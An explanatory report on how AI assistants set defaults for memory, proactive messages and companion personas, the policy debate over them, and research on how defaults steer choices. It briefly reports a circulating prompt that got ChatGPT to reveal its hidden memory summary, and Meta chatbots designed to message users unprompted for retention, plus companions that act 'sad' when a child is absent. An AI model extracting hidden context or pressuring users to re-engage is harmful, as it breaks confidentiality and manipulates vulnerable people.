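# Default settings for memory, proactive messages and companion personas in AI assistants

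## What the features do and how assistants set them

An AI assistant is a program such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. When ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, it carried no information from one conversation to the next and responded only when somebody typed. Companies have since added features that change this. Memory lets an assistant use information from earlier conversations in later ones. A proactive message is a message or notification that the assistant sends without being asked at that moment. A companion persona is a character or manner that presents the assistant as a friend, partner or confidant.

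Memory, proactive messages and companion personas are engagement-heavy features, meaning that they are likely to increase how often or how long people use an assistant. They can also be useful. Companies have to decide whether each one is on or off by default, and people disagree about how they should decide.

### One new account

An adult in the United States might open a free ChatGPT account in December 2026, ask a question about dinner, and never look at the settings.

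Memory is almost certainly on by default for ChatGPT users, though OpenAI does not say so directly. In an April 2025 update to *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), OpenAI extended memory to past chats and promised that the change would not apply to people who had "already opted out". This implies that memory was on for everyone else. By default, OpenAI may also train future models on what users type, according to *Privacy settings in ChatGPT*, a guide from the security software firm Kaspersky. Answers come in a style that OpenAI labels "Default". ChatGPT sends reminders and morning briefings only when users ask for them.

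A default is the setting that applies if the user does nothing, so everything in the last paragraph is a default. Memory is opt-out for her, meaning it stays on until she turns it off. Lockdown Mode, a security setting that limits ChatGPT's access to the web, is opt-in, so she has to turn it on herself.

OpenAI could instead have required an active choice. The sign-up screen could have asked users whether ChatGPT should remember their chats, with neither yes nor no preselected, and made them answer before continuing. ChatGPT's temporary chats, which stay out of the chat history, come close to this, because users can decide before each one whether it may draw on what ChatGPT remembers about them. But if they ignore the question, the chat goes ahead without those memories, so there is still a default.

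Now suppose she is a nurse and signs in through her hospital. In ChatGPT for Healthcare the newest version of memory is off, and it stays off until the hospital's administrator makes it available, as OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains. This is a locked default, one that the user cannot change alone. Parents can hold a similar key. On a teenager's account that a parent has linked to their own, the parent can manage the memory controls, and if the teenager cannot reverse the parent's choice, that setting is locked too. (Some American laws now require settings of this sort for minors.)

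Companies also change defaults after launch. On 14 September 2026, OpenAI changed one for people who connect their medical records or fitness data to ChatGPT (*ChatGPT release notes*, 2026). Unless they have changed their general permission settings, ChatGPT can now use newly connected health data whenever it is relevant without asking each time. It still asks before doing something sensitive, such as emailing a training plan based on the data to a running partner. OpenAI's reason was that more than 70% of Health users had already chosen this setting, but the remaining users, somewhat under 30%, would have to find the menu to get the setting they prefer.

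### How memory works

The language model inside an assistant keeps nothing between conversations. It writes each reply from text called the context, which contains the user's messages, the replies so far, and instructions from the company that the user doesn't see. Giving an assistant a memory therefore means storing some text and adding it to the context later. Who decides what to store has changed over the years.

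At first, users mostly decided what the assistant remembered. OpenAI tested memory in February 2024 and launched it that April as a list of "saved memories". A user could type "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July", and the system would save a note. It could also save some details without being asked. In OpenAI's example, a parent mentions that their toddler loves jellyfish, and the assistant later suggests a jellyfish in a party hat for a birthday card. Users could read the list and delete entries.

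OpenAI's *Dreaming* acknowledges two weaknesses in the list. The assistant forgot anything that wasn't written down, and notes went out of date. In August, for example, a note could still say that a user was going to Singapore when the trip was already over.

On 10 April 2025 OpenAI extended memory to all of a user's past conversations, starting with paying subscribers on the Plus and Pro plans. Free users got a lighter version, which covers recent chats, on 3 June. A background process that OpenAI calls dreaming goes through the chat history and writes a description of the user, so users no longer have to say "remember". Details mentioned in passing can also end up in memory.

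The programmer and blogger Simon Willison describes an effect of ChatGPT's memory in *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier* (2025). He asked ChatGPT to dress his dog in a pelican costume, and the picture it returned had a sign reading "Half Moon Bay" in the background. He had not asked for a sign, but he lives in Half Moon Bay and had mentioned it in other chats. Drawing on an investigation by Johann Rehberger, he concluded that ChatGPT kept a detailed summary of his earlier conversations and inserted it into the context at the start of every new one.

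A prompt circulating at the time got the model to print the summary. It covered how he liked his answers, what he had discussed and roughly when, where he lived, and his fondness for pelicans. It also included figures he had never typed: his account was 237 weeks old, his average message was about 3,957 characters long (the unit is a guess), and 30 of his last 121 messages counted as "good interaction quality" and 9 as bad.

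This evidence comes from one account in May 2025, and a model's printout of its own hidden text may be inexact. One line, for example, listed him as active on eight of the last seven days. OpenAI also now describes a more selective system, which looks for relevant context when it is likely to improve a response. But the basic mechanism, adding stored text to a new conversation, is consistent with everything OpenAI has published about the feature.

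Willison complained that he had less control over the new summary than over the old notes, which he could read and prune. The summary mixed his jokes into his work. It also spoiled a test of whether a model could guess a photo's location, because the summary had already given the model his town. He granted that information from old chats is sometimes useful, but asked for a memory he could confine to a single project, which OpenAI released in August 2025.

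OpenAI replaced the whole system in June 2026, starting with paying users in the United States. Memories now update automatically, so that "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026". A summary page shows the highlights and lets users correct them, and users can return to the old list if they prefer it. Depending on plan and region, memory can also draw on stored files and connected apps such as Gmail. OpenAI warns that the summary may leave things out, and that the list of sources under a reply may not show everything that shaped it.

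Memory lets an assistant tailor its answers to the user. In OpenAI's demonstration, a diver asks what to buy so that an underwater flash will work automatically. Without memory, ChatGPT gives a general checklist and leaves the diver to work out what is compatible. With memory, it names a flash trigger that fits the diver's own camera and housing. Companies pick their best cases for demonstrations, but anyone who has repeatedly typed the same background into a chatbot will recognize the benefit.

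Google did something similar with Gemini in August 2025. TechRadar's *Gemini is about to remember everything, unless you tell it not to* reported that Gemini would refer to past chats by default, at first only with the Gemini 2.5 Pro model. Users can turn this off by switching off "Your past chats" under "personal context" in the settings.

Meta seems to have gone further. Time's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026), which draws on internal instructions, reported that Meta's new assistant Muse maps its users and their contacts, including people who do not use Muse. A setting in the app is little help to those people, whatever its default.

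### What turning memory off leaves in place

If a user turns off memory in ChatGPT, new conversations stop drawing on old ones. The user's past chats remain, and if they turn memory on again, ChatGPT may build new memories from those chats.

A stronger command, "Delete and turn off memory", also deletes the remembered information shown in the summary, but it doesn't delete the chats either. If the user's settings show a separate control for chat history, turning it off schedules what the system derived from past chats for deletion within 30 days but doesn't delete the saved memories. "Don't mention this again" makes a topic come up less often but doesn't make the system forget it.

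ChatGPT stores saved memories separately from chats, so deleting one leaves the other in place. If a user once mentioned a debt and now wants that information removed, she has to delete both the chat and any saved memory made from it, according to OpenAI's instructions. She then has to check the memory summary, archived chats, her stored files and any connected app that also contains the information. OpenAI may still keep a log of a deleted saved memory for up to 30 days, for safety and debugging.

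Even when a user has turned memory off, OpenAI reserves the right to make "limited safety and security uses of context in rare, high-risk situations".

Memory and training are separate settings in ChatGPT, though people easily confuse them. Memory affects what ChatGPT tells a user in later chats, while training uses their conversations to improve models for everyone. The memory setting is under Personalization, and the training setting is under Data controls, labeled "Improve the model for everyone". Either can be on while the other is off, so turning off memory doesn't keep a user's chats out of training. If both are on, OpenAI may train on the remembered information as well as the chats.

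Gemini also has two separate settings. "Your past chats" controls memory, while "Keep Activity" controls whether Google may use some of a person's uploads to improve its services. A simpler option for a single conversation is a temporary chat, which Google does not use for training or personalisation and deletes after 72 hours.

### What sets off a message

Scheduled tasks, the simplest kind of proactive message, run at set times. A user can ask ChatGPT to send a reminder every Monday or watch for concert tickets. A monitoring task searches the web or checks connected apps, and notifies the user only if it finds something worth reporting. OpenAI limits tasks to one run an hour, and free users to three active tasks that run at most once a day. Tasks that the user ignores may pause automatically, a sensible way to return the feature to off when the user loses interest.

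Since August 2026, Plus and Pro subscribers have also been able to use an event to start a task, instead of a set time. The event can be a new email in Gmail, a message in a Slack channel or a change to code on GitHub. The user still wrote the instruction, though she may have forgotten it by the time the assistant's message arrives.

On 25 September 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT Pulse, which sent users updates without being prompted, as a preview for Pro subscribers on their phones. Each night, Pulse used its memory of the user, their chat history and their feedback to research topics that looked relevant, and in the morning it delivered the results as illustrated cards. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) gives dinner ideas and the next steps in training for a triathlon as examples. Pulse could also read Gmail and Google Calendar, but only if the user switched that on.

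OpenAI justified Pulse by arguing that a chatbot that only answers questions is limited by what people know to ask. Fidji Simo, then its head of applications, compared Pulse to the personal assistants of the rich and wanted to make that support "available to everyone". Axios' *With new app, ChatGPT prompts you* (2025), which reported her case, added that not everyone will want a chatbot that speaks first or relies on old chats. OpenAI had considered the risk of creating another endless feed, so the cards lasted a day unless the user saved them or asked a follow-up question, and the set ended with a message saying that was all for today.

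OpenAI planned to bring Pulse to Plus subscribers and then to everybody, but on 17 June 2026 it gave Pro users 14 days' notice that Pulse was ending. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Pulse* attributes the decision to its finding that proactive features are most useful when they are personal, lead to action and let the user steer. Similarly, many student testers before the launch only began to find Pulse useful once they told it what they wanted to see.

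Pulse required memory to be on, and it seems to have started by itself for Pro users who had memory enabled, since OpenAI's instructions explain how to turn Pulse off but describe no step for turning it on. Its replacement is a scheduled task, so anyone who misses the morning cards has to ask for a daily briefing, which amounts to a change of default.

Three months later OpenAI brought back proactive messages in a product called dots. A dot is an agent, a program that carries out work over time rather than only replying. It has its own cloud computer, and Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, reports that it can connect to more than 4,000 apps. The user creates the dot, gives it a goal and sets what it may do without asking. OpenAI launched dots on 29 September 2026 for adults on its Pro and Business Premium plans, except Pro users in Britain, Switzerland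 and the European Economic Area. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, that the release was limited because the feature needs a lot of computing power and because a small start would help the company and its users learn how people use it.

From 28 October, in a test for American Pro users, a dot could also text its owner through the ordinary messaging app on an iPhone or Android phone. The owner opts in once, by choosing "Texting" on the dot's profile, and the dot then picks when to send updates that OpenAI says "may be relevant for you". The examples in Sood (2026), *Your Google Messages chats are getting a ChatGPT upgrade*, still begin with a request. The user asks the dot to watch a product, and it texts her when the price drops. Most of the examples in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, from 2 December, do not. In one, a dot notices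 that the user's internet bill has jumped and looks for a better deal. In another, it finds that the TV she bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper and starts a refund request once she approves.

The same announcement extended dots to Plus subscribers worldwide and to the European countries left out at launch. It also turned dots on by default for large organisations on ChatGPT Enterprise, where they had initially been off. Presumably an employee still has to create a dot, but an administrator no longer has to allow it first.

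Meta has also tried using the user's silence as a trigger for messages. In mid-2025, Business Insider reported that the company was testing chatbot characters that write again after a conversation has ended. Users can build these characters without programming in Meta's AI Studio. Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages* repeats an example from the contractor's guidelines, in which a film-loving character called "The Maestro of Movie Magic" hopes the user is having "a harmonious day" and asks about any new favourite soundtracks.

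In the test, a character could follow up only with a user who had written to it first. If the user ignored the follow-up, the character did not send another. It also had to avoid sensitive subjects unless the user had raised them.

These limits would prevent pestering, but the user still has not given permission, since starting a chat about films is not a request to hear from the character again. Engadget thought the practice came close to a grey area of consent. Unlike a price alert, the Maestro's message gives the user no news. Its purpose is to restart a conversation, and the guidelines openly stated that the aim was to "improve re-engagement and user retention".

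### How instructions and a voice make a persona

A persona is mostly text as well. The model reads a description of how to behave along with the user's message, and follows it when writing the reply. In ChatGPT, part of that description comes from a menu. Besides Default, which is "clear and neutral", OpenAI offers Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. If a user worries that a friend read their message an hour ago and has not replied, ChatGPT set to Efficient replies, "You are assuming intent from silence." With Friendly, it tells them that they are probably overthinking it, but that this is "not a moral failing". The choice affects only ChatGPT's tone, not what it can do or the safety rules it follows.

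ChatGPT has finer controls in addition to the menu. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* describes several, including a warmth setting with the options More, Default and Less. Users can also write custom instructions that tell ChatGPT about themselves and how it should respond. OpenAI says these apply to every new conversation until the user changes or removes them. A saved memory that the user likes serious, professional answers can also make the personality she picked less noticeable.

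Voice and appearance also shape an assistant's persona. Users can choose a voice for spoken conversation, and in October 2026 OpenAI added more voices, including several for languages other than English and an English one called Bubbie. Dots appear as colourful fuzzy creatures that their owners can name.

ChatGPT has no preset for a partner or best friend, but a user can create something close to a confidant by picking the Friendly preset, turning warmth up, writing "talk to me like someone who has known me for years" in the instructions box and leaving memory on. This makes persona the hardest of these features to describe as on or off. Memory has its own setting, but a persona results from several settings that each look harmless, plus the tone the company chose as neutral.

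Companion apps start with a persona rather than a neutral assistant. On Character.AI, people chat with characters that other users have made, and Replika gives each person an AI companion to name and talk to. A neutral mode would defeat the purpose of either app, or of Meta's AI Studio, where a character's creator decides how it looks and behaves before users chat with it.

### Defaults in December 2026

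The table shows the default setting for each feature. "Not established" means the feature could be on or off by default. The entries for Gemini and Meta AI date from 2025, and Google or Meta may have changed the defaults since.

| Assistant | Memory of past chats | Proactive messages | Persona | Training on chats | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal accounts | On, going by OpenAI's opt-out wording | Scheduled tasks and dots wait for the user to set them up | "Default" style, clear and neutral | On | OpenAI, October to December 2026; Kaspersky for training, undated |
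| ChatGPT Enterprise | Newest version off and locked in regulated workspaces; otherwise not established | Dots enabled since 2 December 2026 | Not established | Off | OpenAI, October 2026; OpenAI, December 2026 |
| Gemini (Google) | On | Not established | Not established | On, going by the opt-out wording for "Keep Activity" | TechRadar, August 2025 |
| Meta AI | Not established | Follow-ups from AI Studio characters, in a test, only to users who have written first | In AI Studio, the creator's choice; otherwise not established | Not established | Engadget, mid-2025 |
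| Claude (Anthropic) | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established | None |
| Copilot (Microsoft) | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established | None |
| Character.AI | Not established | Not established | A character from the start | Not established | None |
| Replika | Not established | Not established | A companion from the start | Not established | None |

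## Four views on how the features should be set

ChatGPT remembers adults' past chats unless they opt out, but sends them a morning briefing only if they ask for one. People who argue about settings like these mostly hold one of four views. Some would turn a useful feature on for everyone and make it easy to turn off. Others would leave it off until the user asks for it. A third group would make the user answer yes or no before continuing. A fourth thinks user-controlled settings are not enough, and wants the law to lock settings, ban some designs or impose duties on companies. Few people hold the same view for every feature and every age, and OpenAI has defended two of the views in a single letter.

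### On by default, with an easy off switch

Many people never open a settings menu, so a feature that is off by default won't reach them, even if they would like it. This matters especially for memory, which is worth little until the assistant has something to remember, so a new user can't judge what she is missing. OpenAI defended Pulse, its morning briefing, similarly. O'Leary (2026), in *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*, makes a similar case for teenagers, arguing that memory lets a student continue a long project "without starting over" and lets the assistant notice worrying patterns that a single chat would not reveal.

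Defaults also spare people decisions. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Deciding by Default* that having to choose everything would quickly overwhelm people, and that defaults free up time for the choices they care about. Bioethics Today's *Autonomy by Default* calls the extra effort of choosing a "bandwidth tax" and counts it as an intrusion on autonomy in its own right. Its examples, voter registration and school meals, are easy cases. Unlike a school serving lunch, a company may well gain when people talk to its assistant for longer.

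The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, gives the fullest defence of adjustable settings for children. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) argues that parents should decide, because a feature that is "addictive" or harmful for one child may be valuable for another. Ambrose is troubled by some designs, such as a companion that turns "sad" or "emotionally distant" when a child misses a day, but prefers parental controls to a ban like Colorado's on unpredictable rewards. Ambrose also argues that legal limits on time and memory would mostly require what platforms already offer, and that children would get round time limits by opening second accounts.

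Business groups add that a rule against a feature also removes its harmless uses. An early version of a New York bill, S9051, would have barred chatbots talking with minors from using memories more than 12 hours old. The Business Council of New York State calls that limit "arbitrary" in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* and warns that it would impair account preferences and accessibility features. The group also objects to the bill's restriction on first-person pronouns, under which a shopping assistant could break the law by saying "I found three options for you". It argues that students who use a chatbot because they can't afford a tutor would lose the most.

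The case is weaker where it relies on behaviour as proof of what people want. When Meta let Facebook and Instagram users switch to a chronological feed in 2023, many kept the algorithmic one, and Ambrose concludes that they preferred it. They may have, but people who never got round to switching would also have kept it.

### Off by default

Privacy advocates and the advertising industry argued about default settings years before chatbots had memory. In 2012 Microsoft announced that its browser would ask websites not to track people unless users turned the setting off. The Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade association, replied that a default that blocks content "violates the consumer's right to choose". The ACLU, an American civil liberties group, found this absurd. It argued that Microsoft wasn't taking away any choice, because companies were already tracking people "without their knowledge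 or permission".

Mozilla assumed that a Firefox user who had said nothing had chosen neither tracking nor privacy, so the browser would send no request on her behalf. Websites went on tracking people who sent no request, so in practice saying nothing had the same effect as agreeing to be tracked. Mondaq's *On or Off* argued for the opposite default because it would show people an option they didn't know they had.

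The same reasoning applies to memory. If memory is off by default, a company that wants people to use it has to tell them it exists. With memory on by default, users may discover it by accident, as Simon Willison did when his town's name appeared in a picture of his dog.

Companies also choose the defaults they gain from. *The Devil Is in the Defaults* contrasts legal defaults, which courts and legislators set with the public good in mind, with technological ones, which private companies control entirely. It concludes that legislation should require settings that maximise privacy. Another reason to start with memory off is that a user who turns it off late has to track down whatever the assistant has already stored, whereas turning it on late means having missed some convenience.

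Child-safety groups extend the idea to personas. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Introducing a Non-Personified Chatbot Default Setting as a Safety Guardrail for Minors* starts from people's tendency to see empathy and morality in a program that imitates human conversation. The group proposes that minors get a chatbot without a human-like character unless somebody changes the setting. Companies would then have to decide what a neutral manner is, since no single switch turns a persona off.

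Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz have proposed family accounts for children under 13. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *CHATBOT Act One Pager* (2026), the safeguards in these accounts would start at "the most protective setting", and parents could review them. The safeguards include limits on time and memory and a way to turn off notifications. These settings would work as ordinary defaults for parents, but children could not change them.

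### Make people answer

Setting a feature on or off by default means guessing what users want before they have said. Asking them to choose avoids the guess, and the best-known evidence for this approach comes from pensions. In *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, Carroll, Choi and colleagues studied a large American company that, until November 1997, told new employees to return a form within 30 days saying whether they wanted to join its retirement savings plan. After that, new employees had to telephone if they wanted to join. Three months after hiring, enrolment was 28 percentage points higher among employees who had received the form. Those under the telephone system took up to thirty months to reach similar savings rates.

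So many of the people who had not called were not refusing. They were putting it off. (The form had a fallback as well: the company treated the 5% or so who didn't return it as having said no, though it didn't advertise this.)

Carroll and colleagues also built a mathematical model of when to ask. In the model, each employee has an ideal savings rate, and leaving the default takes an effort that varies from day to day. Waiting for an easy day can be sensible, but people who give too much weight to the present keep waiting. Employees whose ideal rate is far from the default leave at once, while those whose ideal is close lose little by staying. The people in between do worst, because the mismatch is too small to make them act today but large enough to add up over the years.

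The best policy depends on how much people's needs differ and how much they procrastinate. If their needs are similar and they don't delay much, a default in the middle works well. If their needs differ but they delay only a little, a default towards one end can be better, because people who need something very different will switch away from it quickly. If they delay a lot and their needs differ even moderately, making everyone choose is best.

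This complicates OpenAI's reason for changing its default on health data, which was that most Health users had already picked the new setting. In the model, the default that the fewest people will leave isn't always best, because it also matters how much the other users dislike it and whether they dislike it enough to change it.

Supporters of asking acknowledge that it interrupts people at a time they didn't choose and may require a decision they aren't equipped to make. Carroll and colleagues would ask employees how much to save, which they probably know better than their employer does, but would keep a default for how to invest the money, which many of them don't understand. A question about memory at sign-up looks more like the investment question, since the user hasn't yet had a conversation to remember, so it would probably be better to ask after a week or two. Companies could also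 repeat the question, much as the pension researchers suggest asking employees who haven't joined to decide again every year.

Some people would rather not be asked to choose. *Choosing Not to Choose* (Sunstein, 2014) calls overriding that wish "choice-requiring paternalism", and makes the decision to ask depend on how the burden of deciding compares with the harm from mistakes. *Active Choosing or Default Rules?* (Sunstein, 2014) favours asking where people understand the subject and their situations differ, and a default where the subject is complex and unfamiliar.

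Sunstein also likes a compromise, "simplified active choosing", in which people can answer the question or fall back on a default. An assistant could offer "remember my chats", "don't remember them" and "choose for me". This would help a user who doesn't care, but the company would still have to decide what "choose for me" does.

### Take the decision out of the user's hands

The legal scholar Lauren Willis doubts that any of these arrangements can protect people from a company that wants a different result. In *When Nudges Fail* (2013), she draws largely on bank overdrafts to argue that a company with a strong motive to oppose a protective default can easily get customers to opt out if it has access to them. This is easier when customers find the choice confusing and aren't sure what they want.

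Assistants fit this description well. The company can reach its user every time she opens the product. The settings are easy to confuse, and few people have a settled opinion on how much software should know about them. The motive varies more, since a companion app has no purpose if the persona is off, while a company selling an assistant to hospitals may be happy to leave memory off.

Willis (2014) argues in *Why Not Privacy by Default?* that rules about how a company may ask for consent don't solve the problem. The company shapes people's expectations before they see the question and designs everything that surrounds it, so its "push can easily overwhelm a nudge". After Dutch law required websites to get consent before tracking, nearly all of them made consent a condition of entry.

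Willis also thinks a weak choice can be worse than none, because it shifts the blame to the customer. Some American courts have upheld contract clauses that bar class actions partly because the customer could have opted out and didn't. A company facing complaints about memory could likewise point to the off switch. She concludes that lawmakers have to judge the practice itself. She accepts that tracking sometimes does society more good than harm, and doesn't claim that lawmakers would always forbid it.

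The behavioural scientists Chater and Loewenstein (2023), who spent years designing nudges, come to a similar conclusion in *The i-frame and the s-frame*. They distinguish remedies that help individuals cope with a system (the i-frame) from remedies that change its rules (the s-frame), and they now think that their own i-frame work helped corporations resist s-frame changes. BP, for instance, promoted the personal "carbon footprint", which presents climate change as a matter of individual habits. In one set of experiments, people who heard about a green-energy nudge became less willing to support a carbon tax, though their support recovered when they learned how little the nudge would do.

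By this reasoning, a memory switch could weaken the demand for rules about memory, though the effect seems modest so far. Chater and Loewenstein themselves cite a meta-analysis in which people's green behaviour had a small negative effect on their support for policy, and they grant that many system-level policies fail or backfire. Switches also haven't stopped American legislators from introducing bills on chatbots. Ambrose counts nearly 100 such state bills by August 2026.

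Bernstein (2026) makes another argument for law in *From Bans to Recalls*. She says that no maker of companion bots can act safely alone, because it would lose users to rivals that compete for engagement. A legal minimum would let all of them be more careful. She compares proposed bans on companions for children to a product recall, because they would take a dangerous version off the market and leave other chatbots alone.

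Supporters of New York's S9051, later amended as S9051B, base their case mainly on harm to children. According to the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill to Protect Minors from AI Chatbots*, the original bill would forbid chatbots to present themselves to minors as characters or as having a personal relationship with them. It would also bar chatbots from storing and using what minors had said in earlier chats about their mental or physical health. Gonzalez, the bill's sponsor, said that "companion chatbots are endangering our youth" and that every delay leaves more children open to exploitation. James Steyer, who runs the advocacy group Common Sense Media, said that no one under 18 should use unsafe companions.

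Some of these supporters see benefits in chatbots. The New York conference of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, called them potentially "powerful learning supports", and the National Alliance on Mental Illness said that some tools can help when people use them responsibly. But the supporters doubt that families can manage the risks by themselves. Common Sense Media's *Protecting Kids in the AI Era* states the underlying belief that technology is "more powerful and persuasive than the notion of personal responsibility".

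California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan objects to the persona itself. Her California State Assembly release, *OpenAI Announces “Erotica” for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation* (2025), responded to Sam Altman's promise of a ChatGPT that could act "like a friend" by calling such features "precisely what make these products dangerous for vulnerable young people". Bauer-Kahan later helped write SB 1119, which its supporters call Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide after using ChatGPT. His parents said in a California State Senate release that companies had unleashed companion chatbots on children with "vastly inadequate" protection.

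### Where age changes the answer

OpenAI lets adults make most of these choices for themselves. For teenagers, it supports SB 1119, and O'Leary describes the protections in its teen version of ChatGPT as "not optional settings that users can turn off". They include bans on romantic engagement and on encouraging emotional dependence. OpenAI's position on personas for minors is therefore close to that of those who want locked settings.

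In a letter asking Governor Gavin Newsom to sign SB 1119, OpenAI (2026) called memory "integral" to a safe experience for teenagers and praised legislators for preserving "responsible uses" of it. The company had launched its teen version on 18 August 2026, less than two weeks before the bill passed the legislature. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom* reported that it was unclear whether Altman had any part in changes to the bill. A company has good commercial reasons to support a law that resembles its own product, but that doesn't make its argument about memory wrong.

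That argument conflicts with New York's original bill. If a 15-year-old mentions in March that she has stopped eating lunch and asks for a diet plan in May, OpenAI wants ChatGPT to connect the two. The bill's sponsors wanted to stop chatbots from keeping such information about minors, because a companion chatbot could use it to deepen a minor's attachment to it.

Business groups also accept more protections for children than their opposition to particular bills suggests. The California Chamber of Commerce (2026) opposed an earlier draft of SB 1119 unless legislators amended it, but welcomed its general approach of default protections and parental controls. It objected that some duties seemed to cover adult users, and that the draft didn't distinguish harmful encouragement to keep talking from ordinary conversation. Ambrose also approves of a federal bill that would put protective settings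 on minors' accounts.

Conservatives tend to want parents to control the settings. America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Releases New Report on Protecting Children from AI Chatbots* (2026) calls on Congress to require custodial accounts. ITIF also favors parental control, but Ambrose warns against making platforms collect logs of children's chats for parents to read. Some parents don't act in their child's interests, and an older teenager may be asking a chatbot about something that isn't safe to raise at home.

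Almost all of this agreement covers only users under 18. The legislators who want locked settings cite children's vulnerability, but Willis, like Chater and Loewenstein, bases the case on the power of companies, which they also have over adults.

### The facts in dispute

The disagreement is partly about values, such as how far to protect adults from their own choices, but much of it depends on facts.

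One question is how firmly defaults hold. Carroll and colleagues note that many employees stay out of a pension plan even when joining would bring large, certain gains. Sunstein (2016), in *Nudges That Fail*, argues in effect that defaults fail when people already have strong preferences or when somebody "counternudges" them. Willis expects companies to counternudge whenever a default costs them money. If she is right, turning memory or notifications off by default may only lead companies to keep prompting users to turn them on.

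People also disagree about whether asking for consent informs users. The case for keeping features off by default assumes that a company that has to ask for consent will also have to explain the feature. Ambrose expects people to treat chatbot warnings like cookie banners, which most click away unread. Willis is equally pessimistic, citing an icon on targeted adverts that led to an explanation and an opt-out. At most 0.005% of viewers clicked it. A much larger share of people answered the pension form, but it came with a deadline and a lot of other compulsory paperwork, and answering it doesn't prove that they understood it. If Ambrose is right about warnings, it is also unclear how many parents will find and use the controls that ITIF recommends.

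They also disagree about the evidence on harm. In the New York announcement, Steyer called the research "clear", while Ambrose says it doesn't support claims of addiction or of harm on the scale of tobacco. The California Chamber of Commerce says that even researchers who have spent their careers studying technology use haven't reached a clear conclusion. But Ambrose accepts that unhealthy relationships with chatbots contributed to some children's deaths, so the dispute is mainly about how common harm is and which features cause it.

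Finally, choosing well between an opt-in and a lock requires knowing who opts in. Willis warns that the people who leave a protective default may be the ones who most need it, because they are often the most profitable customers. A lonely person who installs a companion app is already looking for the persona, so an opt-in prompt is unlikely to stop him. If most vulnerable users behave like him, an opt-in mainly protects people who were in little danger. It would be more useful if most of them use these features only because they were already on, since it could then protect them without taking the features away from anyone else.

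## How strongly defaults hold, and why

The best evidence on defaults comes from studies of pensions, organ donation and online forms rather than chatbots. People in these studies often kept the default, though less reliably than the most famous results suggest. Even when they kept it, it sometimes had little effect on what they did later.

### Three classic studies

In 2001 the economists Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea described a large American company that had begun automatically enrolling new employees in its retirement savings plan unless they opted out. White, Jiang and Albarracín report in *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) that 86% took part under automatic enrolment, against 50% when people had to sign up themselves. Many new employees also kept the savings rate and investment fund the company had picked for them, a combination few earlier employees had chosen.

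Madrian and Shea compared people hired before and after the change rather than assigning people at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. But those differences would have to be large to explain a gap of 36 percentage points.

In an experiment published in 2003, Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked people online to imagine that they had moved to a new state and had to decide whether to be organ donors. When donating was the default, 82% chose to donate. When not donating was the default, 42% did. When there was no default and people had to choose for themselves, 79% chose to donate.

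Active choice therefore gave nearly the same result as opt-out, which isn't typical. *Options to design more ethical and still successful default nudges* (Lemken, 2021) reviewed 61 studies of defaults. In those that compared opt-in, opt-out and active choice, the results of active choice tended to be closer to those of opt-in. Perhaps most people in the donation experiment already approved of donating and only needed to be asked. We can't assume that most users already approve of a chatbot having memory.

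Johnson and Goldstein also compared European countries and found that the share of people registered as donors was nearly 60 percentage points higher in those that presume consent, according to *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021). People usually quote this result, but it measures registrations, not transplants. White and colleagues cite later research in which donation defaults did not increase donation.

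The classic study closest to a chatbot setting is about privacy. Johnson, Steven Bellman and Gerald Lohse asked members of an online panel whether a researcher could contact them about further health surveys. About half agreed when they had to tick a box to say yes, compared with nearly everyone when they had to tick a box to say no. Few of them probably had a firm opinion about health surveys beforehand.

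### What an average of 0.68 means

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) is a meta-analysis of 58 comparisons between opt-in and opt-out. The comparisons covered 73,675 people, 41,952 of them in a single comparison. People chose an option more often when it was preselected (opt-out) than when they had to select it themselves (opt-in), and the average effect size was d = 0.68.

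The statistic d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. If people give $10 on average under one default and $13.40 under another, and the standard deviation is $5, then d is $3.40 divided by $5, or 0.68.

For yes-or-no choices, Jachimowicz and colleagues used an arcsine transformation. If p is the share of people with a feature on, the usual formula is

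d = 2 × arcsin(√p under opt-out) − 2 × arcsin(√p under opt-in),

with angles in radians. To see what 0.68 would mean for a real setting, take a feature that 50% of people would turn on for themselves. The opt-in term is 2 × arcsin(√0.5), or 1.571. Adding 0.68 gives 2.251. To turn this back into a share, halve it, take the sine and square the result, which gives 0.81. So 50% under opt-in becomes 81% under opt-out, a gain of 31 points.

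The gain depends on where the feature starts. With the same d, a feature that only 10% would turn on goes to 38%, and one that 80% would turn on goes to 98%. Across the 38 yes-or-no comparisons in the meta-analysis, the average gain was 27 points. (Behavioral Scientist's *Defaults Are Not the Same by Default*, a popular account of the research, says people choose the preselected option "27 percent more often", but the figure is in percentage points.)

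By the same formula, Madrian and Shea's result comes to about 0.80 and the organ donation experiment to about 0.86, so the examples that made defaults famous had stronger effects than the average default.

Results also varied widely around the average. Of the 58 comparisons, 46 found a clear effect in the expected direction, ten found no clear effect and two found the reverse. In one of those two, researchers asked parents about vaccinating their sons against human papillomavirus. When vaccination was the default, 52% chose it, compared with 75% when it wasn't.

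Jachimowicz and colleagues estimate that about 98% of the variation between results reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. Somebody who sets a new default therefore can't expect an effect close to the average of 0.68.

### Endorsement, ease and endowment

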